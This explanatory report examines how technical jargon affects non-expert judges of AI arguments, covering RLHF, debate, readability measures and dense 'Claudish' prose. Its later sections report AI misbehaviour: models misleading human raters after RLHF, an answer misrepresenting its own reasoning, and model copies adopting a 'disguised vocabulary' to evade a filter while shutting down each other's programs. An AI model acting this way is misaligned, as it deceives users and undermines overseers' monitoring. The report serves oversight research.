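# Technical jargon and the non-expert judge of AI arguments

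## Why non-experts are asked to judge AI arguments

In research on supervising AI, a lay judge is a person who must decide whether an argument is right without expertise in its subject. Companies train AI systems partly on people's opinions of the systems' answers, and several proposals for supervising stronger systems also leave the final decision to a person who reads an argument. Experts tend to argue in jargon, which consists of words, abbreviations or special senses of words that a specialist group uses and most outsiders do not know. How jargon affects the judge's decision depends on what the decision is used for.

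### How human ratings train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences by repeatedly showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

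The usual reward model rests on a formula called Bradley–Terry. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only through the raters' choices. If raters pick the answer that sounds more thorough, such answers get higher scores, and the last step trains the language model to sound thorough. Lambert notes that even careful raters often choose an answer that isn't correct, since it only has to be better than the other one shown.

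Asking non-experts to judge AI arguments is reasonable because judging is usually easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person who can see whether a robot has done a backflip but could never steer it through one. Likewise, a reader can often tell a clear letter from a muddled one without being able to write the clear one.

Suppose somebody hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in 2019, expect this arrangement to produce lazy and incorrect answers. The physicist earns nothing for the hard part, which is getting the physics right. They also mention a simulated agent that learned the wrong behaviour in three dimensions because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip that the rater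 saw. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that ratings can track an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the rater's own views, and training then rewards those qualities. All of this can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system that learns from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from them.

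Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone for this kind of training. They also use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and AI models as raters. Lambert says the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. Developers still use human raters, however, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

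### Supervising a system that knows more than the rater

Hiring experts as raters is a good solution for many questions, but experts are non-experts outside their own fields, as a cardiologist would be when judging an argument about contract law. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, add that some questions require more specialities than any one person has, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could answer questions that require deeper expertise than anyone has.

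Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully evaluate themselves. Its meaning has shifted slightly over time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the problem in 2016 was how to make the most of limited human oversight, and by 2022 it was how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it more broadly as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones, which need not involve a person at every point. For example, an official might ask a model for a long report on public policy and be unable to tell whether its science is right. A scalable-oversight method might have a second model look for errors, so that the official can consider the alleged errors when rating the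 report.

Of the methods in this family, debate relies most on argument. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

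The debate stops there if the first system doesn't expect any reply to change the judge's mind. It cannot switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons a claim loses. This rule keeps debates short. A full comparison of destinations would branch into beaches, prices, weather and jet lag, but the judge sees only one line of argument, on the theory that two strong opponents will focus on the point that matters most.

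Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. For example, an experimenter might assign a model the wrong answer to a question about two medicines and have it make the best case it can. The judge may question the model, but there is no opponent to point out what it left out. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF, because raters in RLHF also see a persuasive answer with no opponent to attack it.

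Any of these methods is hard to test on the questions that matter most, because nobody knows the right answers and so nobody can say whether the method found them. Sandwiching avoids this problem by having non-experts supervise a model on questions whose answers experts know, so that the supervision can be scored. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people with no clinical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they grade the advice the group obtained.

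These protocols are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production, and the Singapore document warns that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. The section "What sandwiching and debate experiments show" covers the experiments.

### Two premises, one of them about people

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

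Their supporting argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Replace the human judge by a computer program that can do only a modest amount of work. On its own it solves only fairly easy problems. Let two debaters with unlimited computing power argue in front of it for many rounds, and if they play perfectly it can settle any problem in the class called PSPACE, which takes in far harder ones. (These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and as much time as it likes.)

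A judge can settle a question it could not answer alone, such as how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states a total. Bob says she is lying, so she must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. Bob names that half, and Alice splits it again. If the enormous number is 100 binary digits long, about 100 halvings leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

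But the judge here is a program that never gets the last step wrong. The theorem shows how far a debate can take a judge who recognises the decisive flaw when it arrives, and it assumes that the judge will. Liu and colleagues state this further premise directly: exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. One could reply that the original claim already covers this, because "harder to lie" has to mean harder to get away with lying in front of a particular judge, and late in their paper Irving and colleagues do add the words "given a human judge". It is still worth treating the two premises separately, because an opponent may find the weak point in a false argument and the human judge may fail to recognise it.

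Irving and colleagues worry about this, and their example involves jargon. Two systems argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. They eventually narrow the dispute to four statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; and the free functor is unique. Both systems accept the first three, but one of them, Alice, denies the last. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still rule against Alice by treating the terms like letters in algebra: X is the partner of Y, there is only one Y, nothing has more than one partner, so there is only one X.

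That is encouraging up to a point, but a familiar word can have a special sense that an outsider doesn't know about. Mathematicians who call left adjoints "unique" mean that any two of them are interchangeable, not that there is only one. The difference does no harm here, but a judge who doesn't know about it can't tell when it would. Irving and colleagues ask, "Are humans good at checking logical statements containing words they do not understand?", and leave the question open. They consider an honest admission of ignorance an acceptable way for a debate to fail, but warn that a successful lie could be disastrous.

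Building better debaters cannot settle the second premise. This is the main point of Irving and Askell, who argue that AI safety needs psychologists and other social scientists because the open questions concern human reasoning and bias. When they wrote, AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed putting people in all the roles, with two experts arguing and a layperson judging. They suspect that debate improves the judgment of people above some threshold of ability and worsens it for people below, because the winning strategy is then to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They call this only an intuition, and they don't claim to know which side of the threshold people are on. They also hope that the ability to judge arguments is separate from knowledge of a subject, so that a good judge in one field might remain good in another where she has no expertise.

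### What a lay judge may lack

"Without expertise" covers at least three shortages: of facts, of vocabulary and of the skill to check an argument. They call for different remedies.

In many debate experiments, the judge lacks only facts that the debaters have. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and quote from it to a judge who has not. The judge knows all or nearly all the words in the quotations but doesn't know the plot. Quotations supply the missing facts, and Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* points out that in a long enough debate the two sides would end up quoting the whole story.

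Quoting a source doesn't help a judge who lacks the vocabulary to understand it. The judge of the functor debate could use almost none of the facts in the relevant textbook, even if she had the whole book in front of her.

One question that Barnes and colleagues set their judges shows why a judge needs the skill to check an argument even when it contains no jargon. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, with or without the bubble. A judge who doesn't know to compare weights rather than volumes can understand every sentence of a wrong answer and agree with it.

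Real cases mix the three shortages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) pick scientific topics that few laypeople know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and hide no text from their judges. This is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, but when a judge goes wrong, it is hard to tell which shortage caused the mistake.

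This report is about vocabulary and how it affects the other two. An unfamiliar term can keep the judge from understanding a fact that is on the page. It can also hide a missing step that she would have caught in plain words. A judge who has had every term explained may still do no better on the ice cube question.

### Scoring a judge

When the experimenter knows the right answers, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. With two possible answers, random guessing averages 50%, so a judge who scores 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

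Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge was. Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and how often she is right. Of all the rulings she makes at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Suppose two judges each get 70% of questions right, but one always reports 70% confidence and the other always reports 95%. One common score, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first judge scores 0.21 and the second about 0.27. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the second judge. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a judge who guesses at random and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though his rulings are useless.

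Carro and colleagues ask their judges for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, where 0 means not at all confident. A judge with no idea might reasonably enter 0 and would still be right half the time, so researchers can't treat the ratings directly as probabilities.

In debate, the judge's confidence can also feed directly into training. In the set-up Bowman describes in his talk, if the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the other debater gets a small penalty. The judge can stay at 50–50 if neither side has given her a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer, even when one has clearly argued better. Bowman is content for many debates to end undecided as long as the confident rulings are right. This is demanding for the judge, who has to notice when she has not understood.

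## What jargon density is and how to measure it

Jargon density is the share of a text's words that are jargon for a given reader. A page full of jargon for one reader can have none for another. An invented argument about a drug for high blood pressure will help distinguish jargon from the other things that make a text hard to judge.

### One argument, written twice

A specialist in clinical trials might write:

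> ITT null; PP shows −6 mmHg; non-adherence ignorable, so the PP estimate is causal.

In plain words, the argument is:

> Among everyone assigned the drug, blood pressure did not fall, but it fell by 6 points among those who kept taking it. Those who stopped were no different from those who carried on, so the 6-point fall shows what the drug does.

"ITT" stands for intention to treat, an analysis that compares people by the group the researchers put them in, whether or not they took the drug. "PP" stands for per protocol, an analysis that includes only people who followed the instructions. "Null" means that the trial found no clear difference, "mmHg" is the unit of blood pressure (millimetres of mercury), and "non-adherence" means not taking the drug as instructed. "Ignorable", a statistician's term, means roughly that people's decision to stop taking the drug had nothing to do with how their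 blood pressure would have turned out anyway.

For a reader who knows none of these terms, 7 of the 14 words in the dense version are jargon ("PP" occurs twice), which is a density of 50%. A nurse probably knows "mmHg" and "non-adherence", so the density for her is 5 out of 14, or about 36%. For a trial statistician, it is zero. The plain version has a density of zero for all three readers.

The argument depends on a doubtful claim about the people who stopped taking the drug, and a lay judge can see why it is doubtful from the plain version. People often stop taking a drug because it makes them feel ill or doesn't seem to work, and those who continue may also exercise more and eat less salt. Researchers usually assign the drug at random, but patients choose whether to keep taking it.

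The judge can even do some arithmetic. Suppose half of the people assigned the drug kept taking it. If their blood pressure fell by 6 points on average and the average for the whole group didn't change, the other half's must have risen by 6. But if the people who stopped were just like the rest, there is no obvious reason why going without the drug would raise their blood pressure, so the judge knows to ask the specialist about it. The specialist may have an answer, such as that the trial was too small to detect a modest fall in the whole group. "Null" allows for that possibility, but the plain version also loses some information by saying "did not fall" instead.

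In the dense version, the same premise is just two words, "non-adherence ignorable". An outsider could easily think this means that so few people stopped that it made no difference.

### Compression and other sources of difficulty

The dense version is also shorter, at 14 words against 41. Writers compress text by leaving out steps, connecting words and context that an expert reader can supply. Here the specialist left out why ignorable non-adherence would make the estimate causal, and a reader couldn't recover that step from a glossary.

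A text can be compressed without containing any jargon, as in "No fall overall; 6 points in those who stuck with it; dropouts no different, so it works." Every word is familiar, but a reader without the context can't tell what fell or what people stuck with. Experts have good reason to write this way for each other. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* describes jargon as shorthand for complex ideas, which loses its value when either person in a conversation is not an expert.

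Long sentences are a separate problem from jargon, and the dense version has none. Stacked nouns are also a separate problem. "Blood pressure drug trial dropout rate comparison" contains no difficult word, but the reader has to work out that it means a comparison of how often people drop out of trials of drugs for blood pressure.

Ordinary words used in special senses, like "unique" in the functor debate, also count as jargon. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* gives "security" as an example from law, alongside "estoppel", which isn't an ordinary word. A reader will notice that she doesn't know "estoppel", but she may assume she understands "security" or "ignorable", so she will tend to underestimate a text's jargon density.

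Labels that a writer has newly coined aren't strictly jargon, because no specialist group uses them, but they can also confuse readers. For example, a writer might call the people who kept taking a drug "stayers" and then discuss "the stayer effect". Neither a dictionary nor an expert can explain the phrase, so the reader depends on the writer to define it.

### Readability formulas

The best-known measures of difficulty use only the lengths of words and sentences. Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published the Reading Ease formula in 1948:

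$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. A score between 60 and 70 should suit readers aged 13 to 15, and a score below 30 suits university graduates. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses the same two ratios to give an American school grade:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

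Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed this second formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. They then removed every fifth word from 18 passages from Navy training manuals and had each person fill in the blanks in nine of them. A passage counted as ninth-grade, for example, if half of the people reading at that level could fill in at least 35% of its blanks. The researchers then looked for the weights on sentence length and word length that best predicted these grades.

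The grades therefore reflected a test of understanding, at least for those readers and manuals. But Kincaid and colleagues suspected that readability formulas overstate how hard technical writing is for technicians, because such writing repeats long words that technicians already know.

The plain version of the blood-pressure argument has 41 words, 3 sentences and 53 syllables:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{41}{3} - 84.6 \times \frac{53}{41} \approx 83.6$$

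$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{41}{3} + 11.8 \times \frac{53}{41} - 15.59 \approx 5.0$$

The dense version is one sentence of 14 words. If the reader pronounces the abbreviations letter by letter and "−6" as "minus six", it has 32 syllables:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times 14 - 84.6 \times \frac{32}{14} \approx -0.7$$

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times 14 + 11.8 \times \frac{32}{14} - 15.59 \approx 16.8$$

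So far the formulas give sensible results, rating the plain version as suitable for a ten-year-old and the dense one for a graduate. But the scores could change if a program counted each abbreviation or number as a single syllable, or if a writer joined the three plain sentences with semicolons, as the specialist did.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
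| Dense, abbreviations spelled out | 14 | 1 | 32 | −0.7 | 16.8 |
| Dense, one syllable per abbreviation or figure | 14 | 1 | 23 | 53.6 | 9.3 |
| Plain, three sentences | 41 | 3 | 53 | 83.6 | 5.0 |
| Plain, joined by semicolons | 41 | 1 | 53 | 55.9 | 15.7 |

With both changes, the plain version scores over six grades harder than the dense one on the grade formula, even though no words in either version have changed.

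Better counting would fix that, but not the larger problem that the formulas ignore meaning and word order. *The language faculty that wasn't* compares two sentences: "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" and "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away." They mean roughly the same thing, but most people can't follow the second. Both use the same twelve words, so both get a Reading Ease of 103, which rates them easier than almost anything in print. The formulas also don't measure whether an argument is valid. If "no" is deleted from "no different" in the plain version, the conclusion no longer follows, but the Reading Ease only drops from 83.6 to 83.3.

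### Counting rare words

A more direct way to look for jargon is to check how often each word occurs in writing for the general public. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, built a free online tool called the De-Jargonizer on this principle. They collected about 250,000 articles that the BBC had published between 2012 and 2015, over 90 million words in all, and counted every word form. A form with more than 1,000 appearances is common, one with 50 to 1,000 is mid-frequency, and anything rarer is jargon. The tool colours the words of a text accordingly and gives it a score:

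$$\text{Score} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\%\ \text{mid-frequency}) - (\%\ \text{jargon})$$

In one tested abstract, 16% of the words were mid-frequency and 27% were jargon. Mid-frequency words count half, so the score is 100 − 8 − 27 = 65. The abstract's writers also wrote a summary for lay readers, which had 20% mid-frequency words and 8% jargon and scores 100 − 10 − 8 = 82.

That was a large improvement by the standards of the field. Rakedzon and colleagues ran the tool on 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals that had asked for summaries to avoid acronyms and complex terminology wherever possible. The average share of jargon fell only from 10% in the abstracts to 8% in the summaries in *PLOS Computational Biology*, and from 17% to 12% in *PLOS Genetics*.

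A word's rarity in the news is still only a proxy for whether readers know it. The tool marks "functionally" as jargon, though most people who know "functional" could work it out. It also rated "fatigue" as mid-frequency in an engineering text, where the word refers to how materials weaken under repeated stress. And because the tool counts single words, it can't recognise a technical phrase made of ordinary ones. If the specialist had written out "intention to treat" in full, the score would have improved without helping the lay reader understand the term.

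### How many of the words a reader needs

Rakedzon and colleagues judged the summaries against a target of at most 2% unfamiliar words, or one in 50. The target comes from a study by Hu and Nation, who concluded that readers need to know 98% of the words in a text to understand it accurately. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski, who studied adults reading in a second language, put the minimum at 95%, or one unknown word in 20. By either standard, a layperson who knows half the words of the dense blood-pressure argument knows too few to understand it.

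These thresholds are useful as warnings, but passing one doesn't mean that a lay judge can follow an argument. Suppose the specialist uses the first two plain sentences and then writes, "Stopping was ignorable, so the second figure shows what the drug does." The judge knows every word except "ignorable," which expresses the doubtful premise. She still knows 32 of the text's 33 words, or 97%, and a few more plain sentences of background would take that past 98%.

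The same amount of jargon can feel harder to read on one subject than on another. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) had 393 Americans read messages in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each message came in a version with 20 jargon terms and a version with simpler words in their place, and readers rated how easy it felt on a 7-point scale. Jargon lowered the rating by about 0.7 points for messages about federal emergency policy and about 0.5 for those about flood risk, but made no clear difference for those about COVID-19. The researchers suggest that people who badly want information don't mind working for it. They measured how easy the messages felt, not how well readers understood them, so motivated readers may still have missed just as much.

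### Predicting what a particular reader will not know

A jargon measure based on word counts gives a text the same score for every reader, even though readers know different terms. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how much readers differ in *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*. They asked 11 people with master's degrees or doctorates in computer science how familiar they were with 956 important terms from 100 abstracts in fields outside computer science. When the researchers grouped the ratings as familiar or unfamiliar, all 11 people agreed on only 19% of the terms, and they split about evenly on 15%.

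Self-reports can be wrong, so Guo and colleagues also asked each person to define ten of the terms without looking anything up. The definitions matched the ratings 81% of the time. Most mismatches occurred when people worked out a definition from the abstract, so the ratings seem a fair guide to what these readers knew beforehand.

*Explain Less, Understand More* (Wu, Wang and Guo, 2025) later used the same ratings to adapt a small open model to each of the 11 readers, and scored the predictions by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the terms it should and wrongly picks out few others. The personalised models scored 77.9. Models trained on the other ten readers' ratings scored 64.7, and GPT-4, which had information about the reader but was not trained on the ratings, scored 64.2. GPT-4 found 98.7% of the terms it should have, but more than half of the terms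 it picked out were wrong.

Flagging too many terms may be an acceptable error, because an unnecessary definition takes the reader only a few seconds to read, while a missing one may leave her unable to follow the argument. For much the same reason, *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (2024), a pilot with two readers, scored its predictions by a measure that gives more weight to finding terms than to avoiding false alarms.

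Wu and colleagues also found that knowing a reader's background is a poor substitute for asking her about the terms. Models trained only on each researcher's publications scored 54.6. Adding a tenth of the researcher's ratings, roughly 60 terms, raised the score to 77.0, almost as good as using them all. A supervision scheme could collect that many ratings from a judge in one sitting. But all 11 readers were computer scientists, and the models only had to classify terms that another model had already picked out as important. Nobody has shown that the models would catch a word like "ignorable" in the middle of an argument, or that they work for people with no scientific training.

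### Experiments on legal language

None of these tools measures how much of a reader's trouble comes from vocabulary and how much from sentence structure. A researcher has to change one while holding the content fixed to find out. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson did this with contracts in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022).

They began by comparing contracts with nine other kinds of English, using about 10 million words in total. Contracts had far more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitals and center-embedding, in which a writer puts one clause in the middle of another, as in the sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse. One contract sentence covers what happens if "any payment or benefit by the Company" is subject to tax, but the reader has to get through 22 words in brackets defining "Total Payments" before reaching the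 verb. Moving the definition into a separate sentence solves the problem.

The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 184 people. They wrote short contract passages in pairs with the same content, one in legal style and one without the difficult features. Dinerstein's *Understanding Lawyers* reports that each participant read six passages, three of each kind, and answered questions about them. People understood and remembered less of the legal versions. Center-embedding hurt recall the most. Rare words also did harm, and readers did better with "tenant" and "landlord" than with "lessee" and "lessor", as MIT News' *Objection* reports. Passive verbs and capitals did not affect understanding.

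A later study gave the same tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives the recall figures for both groups:

| Readers | Legal style | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Non-lawyers remembered as much of the plain versions as lawyers did of the legal ones, so rewriting helped them at least as much as legal training would have. However, the researchers wrote the passages for the study, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary contract. The questions also tested what people took from a text, and a judge needs more than that to decide whether an argument is right.

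The tangled syntax doesn't seem to come from the content. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked 200 people to write either a law against some crime or a story about someone committing it. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of one. In both experiments, people used more center-embedding when writing laws. Adding details to an earlier draft did not increase it, which counts against the theory that lawyers produce these sentences by patching old documents. The researchers think writers use the style to signal authority.

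How far the result extends beyond law depends on whether a field's terms have everyday equivalents. According to JD Supra, the 2022 paper contrasts "ex post facto", which just means "after the fact", with "quark", which has no everyday equivalent. Even in law, some terms are hard to replace. University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* objects that the study's contracts were commercial ones between parties with their own lawyers, and that replacing a term that has a settled legal meaning can create risk. It adds that there are fewer such terms than lawyers tend to claim. Courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words in one standard agreement for buying property.

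The blood-pressure argument contains both kinds of term. The judge loses nothing if "mmHg" becomes "points". "Ignorable" has no everyday equivalent, so the plain version needed a clause about those who stopped and those who carried on. That clause is a stronger claim than the original, because statisticians also call non-adherence ignorable when the two groups differ in ways they have measured and allowed for.

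## How AI systems come to write dense prose

The specialist who wrote "non-adherence ignorable" was writing for other specialists, but some current AI models write in much the same way for non-specialists. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is a well-documented case, and its style has its own nickname.

### Reasoning text and final answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a lay judge usually sees only the answer. Even software developers get only a summary of Claude Fable 5's reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. Unreadable reasoning is therefore mainly a problem for researchers who monitor models, though it may also show how dense writing develops.

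In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The company found the model's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It tended to be telegraphic or full of jargon, and a few passages were almost completely illegible.

Some of the evidence comes from an automated audit in which two AI models together ran each Claude model through about 2,900 simulated sessions. A third AI model scored the transcripts on several dozen traits, including "illegible thinking". Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on that trait than the three earlier models in the comparison. An AI scorer can probably parse jargon better than a layperson, so these scores may understate how hard the text is for people to read.

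The worst passages appeared while the model was training on a card puzzle. It started in ordinary English, but in most of the episodes with long reasoning it gradually slid into its own notation. One fragment reads "J♦-cell-✗-FULL", which seems to mean that the jack of diamonds can't go into a holding space because every space is occupied. The model also wrote about "the triangle", apparently its name for three cards that all needed a space at once. It usually went back to normal prose shortly before it took an action or addressed a person.

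Reasoning text has become easier to follow since June, but it has not returned to the level of Claude Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic reported that the newer Opus 5's reasoning was less legible than Opus 4.8's. But when the company reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million of Opus 5's training episodes, it did not find the reasoning drifting into private notation. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 for legibility and ahead of Mythos 5.

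Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee an honest answer, however. Anthropic gives an example in which Opus 5 had to work out how a pattern of diagonal lines would look on a folded cube. Its reasoning plainly stated that it was choosing B because that was the typical answer to this kind of problem. But in its answer to the user, it explained that the diagonals had to meet end to end and that only one option allowed this. It had not done that analysis, though anyone who saw only the answer would think it had.

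### What users call Claudish

People also complain about the text that Claude writes for them. Anthropic staff and outside testers who tried Mythos 5 before its release both reported dense, difficult writing in places and less explanation of what the model was doing. The style's nickname is "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary in very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. He says other coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) tend to use it too.

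Two of his examples are "load-bearing" and "gated on". A load-bearing wall holds up part of a building, and a load-bearing assumption is one that the conclusion depends on. If a customer's refund is "gated on" an audit, she won't get the refund until the audit happens, but she can't tell from the phrase whether the audit only has to finish or has to come out in her favour.

A blogger at slhck.info quotes a harder sentence, which made the blogger rewrite Claude's standing instructions: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". Its terms probably mean the following:

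| Term | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| cap | put a limit on |
| study-lifecycle handlers | the pieces of code that run when a study starts, changes or ends |
| hung | frozen |
| wedge | jam |
| deep-link | a link that opens a particular page inside an app |

In plain words, the advice is to limit the code that manages studies, so that one frozen study can't stop a link from working. Even with every term explained, the reader has to guess what kind of limit it is. It is probably a time limit, but it could be a limit on how many studies run at once. The sentence still scores about 61 on the Reading Ease formula because nearly all its words are short, and that score should suit a reader of 13 to 15.

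Another of the blogger's examples begins, "This is a real fleet-storm collapse." The sentences that follow suggest that "collapse" is a recommendation that the program merge all the alerts into one when many devices report trouble at once. A lay reader would assume that something had failed.

The blogger also describes a problem that a glossary would not fix. When someone asks Claude to correct a report, it often writes the new version as if the reader already knew the old one. One heading was "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated", although a new reader would not have seen the original claims about either.

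Dense text can be long. In *Write for people*, Boykis (2026) says she can no longer follow many descriptions of proposed code changes, now that AI models write so many of them. She is happy with "Bumped dependencies", which tells any programmer that somebody has updated the outside software a program relies on. She objects to a version that calls this "a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices" and then goes on for another sentence. The long version keeps the jargon and adds almost nothing to help an outsider.

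### Long runs and other agents

One possible cause is that a model working for hours reads mostly its own text. Language models choose each word based on the text so far, so shorthand in a model's notes makes further shorthand more likely. The model may also have invented labels that only someone who has read its notes would understand.

The card puzzle fits this explanation, since the language got worse as the reasoning got longer. Similarly, Anthropic reports that after many steps of running programs and looking things up, Fable 5 can give users chains of arrows, overly technical phrasing and references to reasoning they never saw.

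But long runs also tend to involve hard problems, and neither observation shows whether length or difficulty is the cause. The blogger at slhck.info has the impression that Claude's prose gets worse the longer it has been talking to itself, yet Claude wrote "fleet-storm collapse" after a single turn. Long runs probably make the problem worse, but they can't be the whole explanation.

Dense reasoning may also have been a side effect of something Anthropic wanted. The company had another of its models compare a draft of the June card with internal discussions. The resulting review, which Anthropic printed and considered broadly reasonable, listed the legibility of reasoning among the things that had got worse. According to the review, staff had expected some of the declines as likely results of decisions to improve other aspects of Mythos 5, but it didn't specify which declines or which decisions.

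Some users suspect that models write densely because so much of what they write is for other models. Fable 5 hands parts of a task to other agents more readily than its predecessors did, and another agent doesn't need "load-bearing" explained. This would make the style useful, but it doesn't show that writing for other agents caused it. The idea is still conjecture, though researchers could test it by comparing models trained in teams with otherwise similar models trained alone.

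A more worrying possibility is that models write obscurely to hide something. In one incident Anthropic describes, several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a workspace and began shutting down one another's programs. Some decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly believed a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords. The rest of the evidence points away from concealment. Mythos 5 reasoned more densely than the earlier Mythos Preview but was generally worse at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. The researchers also found little sign of deceptive actions when they reviewed its training.

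### Training on technical text and code

Deng points out that many Claudish terms already existed in some technical field, and that Claude can draw on more of these fields than any one person could. Boykis blames the training text more directly. In her view, a model trained to complete sentences from the internet's technical documentation has never had human understanding as its goal.

The blogger at slhck.info suspects that dense prose comes from a later stage of training, in which models practise editing code. Programmers usually review a change as a "diff", a list of the lines added or removed, and they can look up the rest of the program. A model that writes a report in the same way will describe what has changed without explaining what was there before, which a new reader doesn't know.

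That explains headings about misstated causes well, but it doesn't explain "wedge". The documentation theory explains the vocabulary better than the missing context. Neither writer tested these explanations, so both remain conjecture. A developer could test the documentation theory by comparing a model's prose before and after it trains on code.

### Graders that reward presentation

There is better evidence that grading affects how models present their work. As the first section explained, a model trained on people's choices learns whatever those people reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured one effect of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

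After the training, people accepted more of the models' answers, although the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers did not intend to make the models misleading. The programs also became less readable, which is the experiment's closest parallel to dense prose. Hard-to-read code can help a model win approval if the person checking it runs out of time before finding the error.

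Models may also learn to please AI graders. In its June card, Anthropic examined coding exercises from training in which part of the reward depended on another model's rating of Claude's behavior. In some of these exercises, Claude's internal activity suggested it was aware of a grader, even though it almost never mentioned one.

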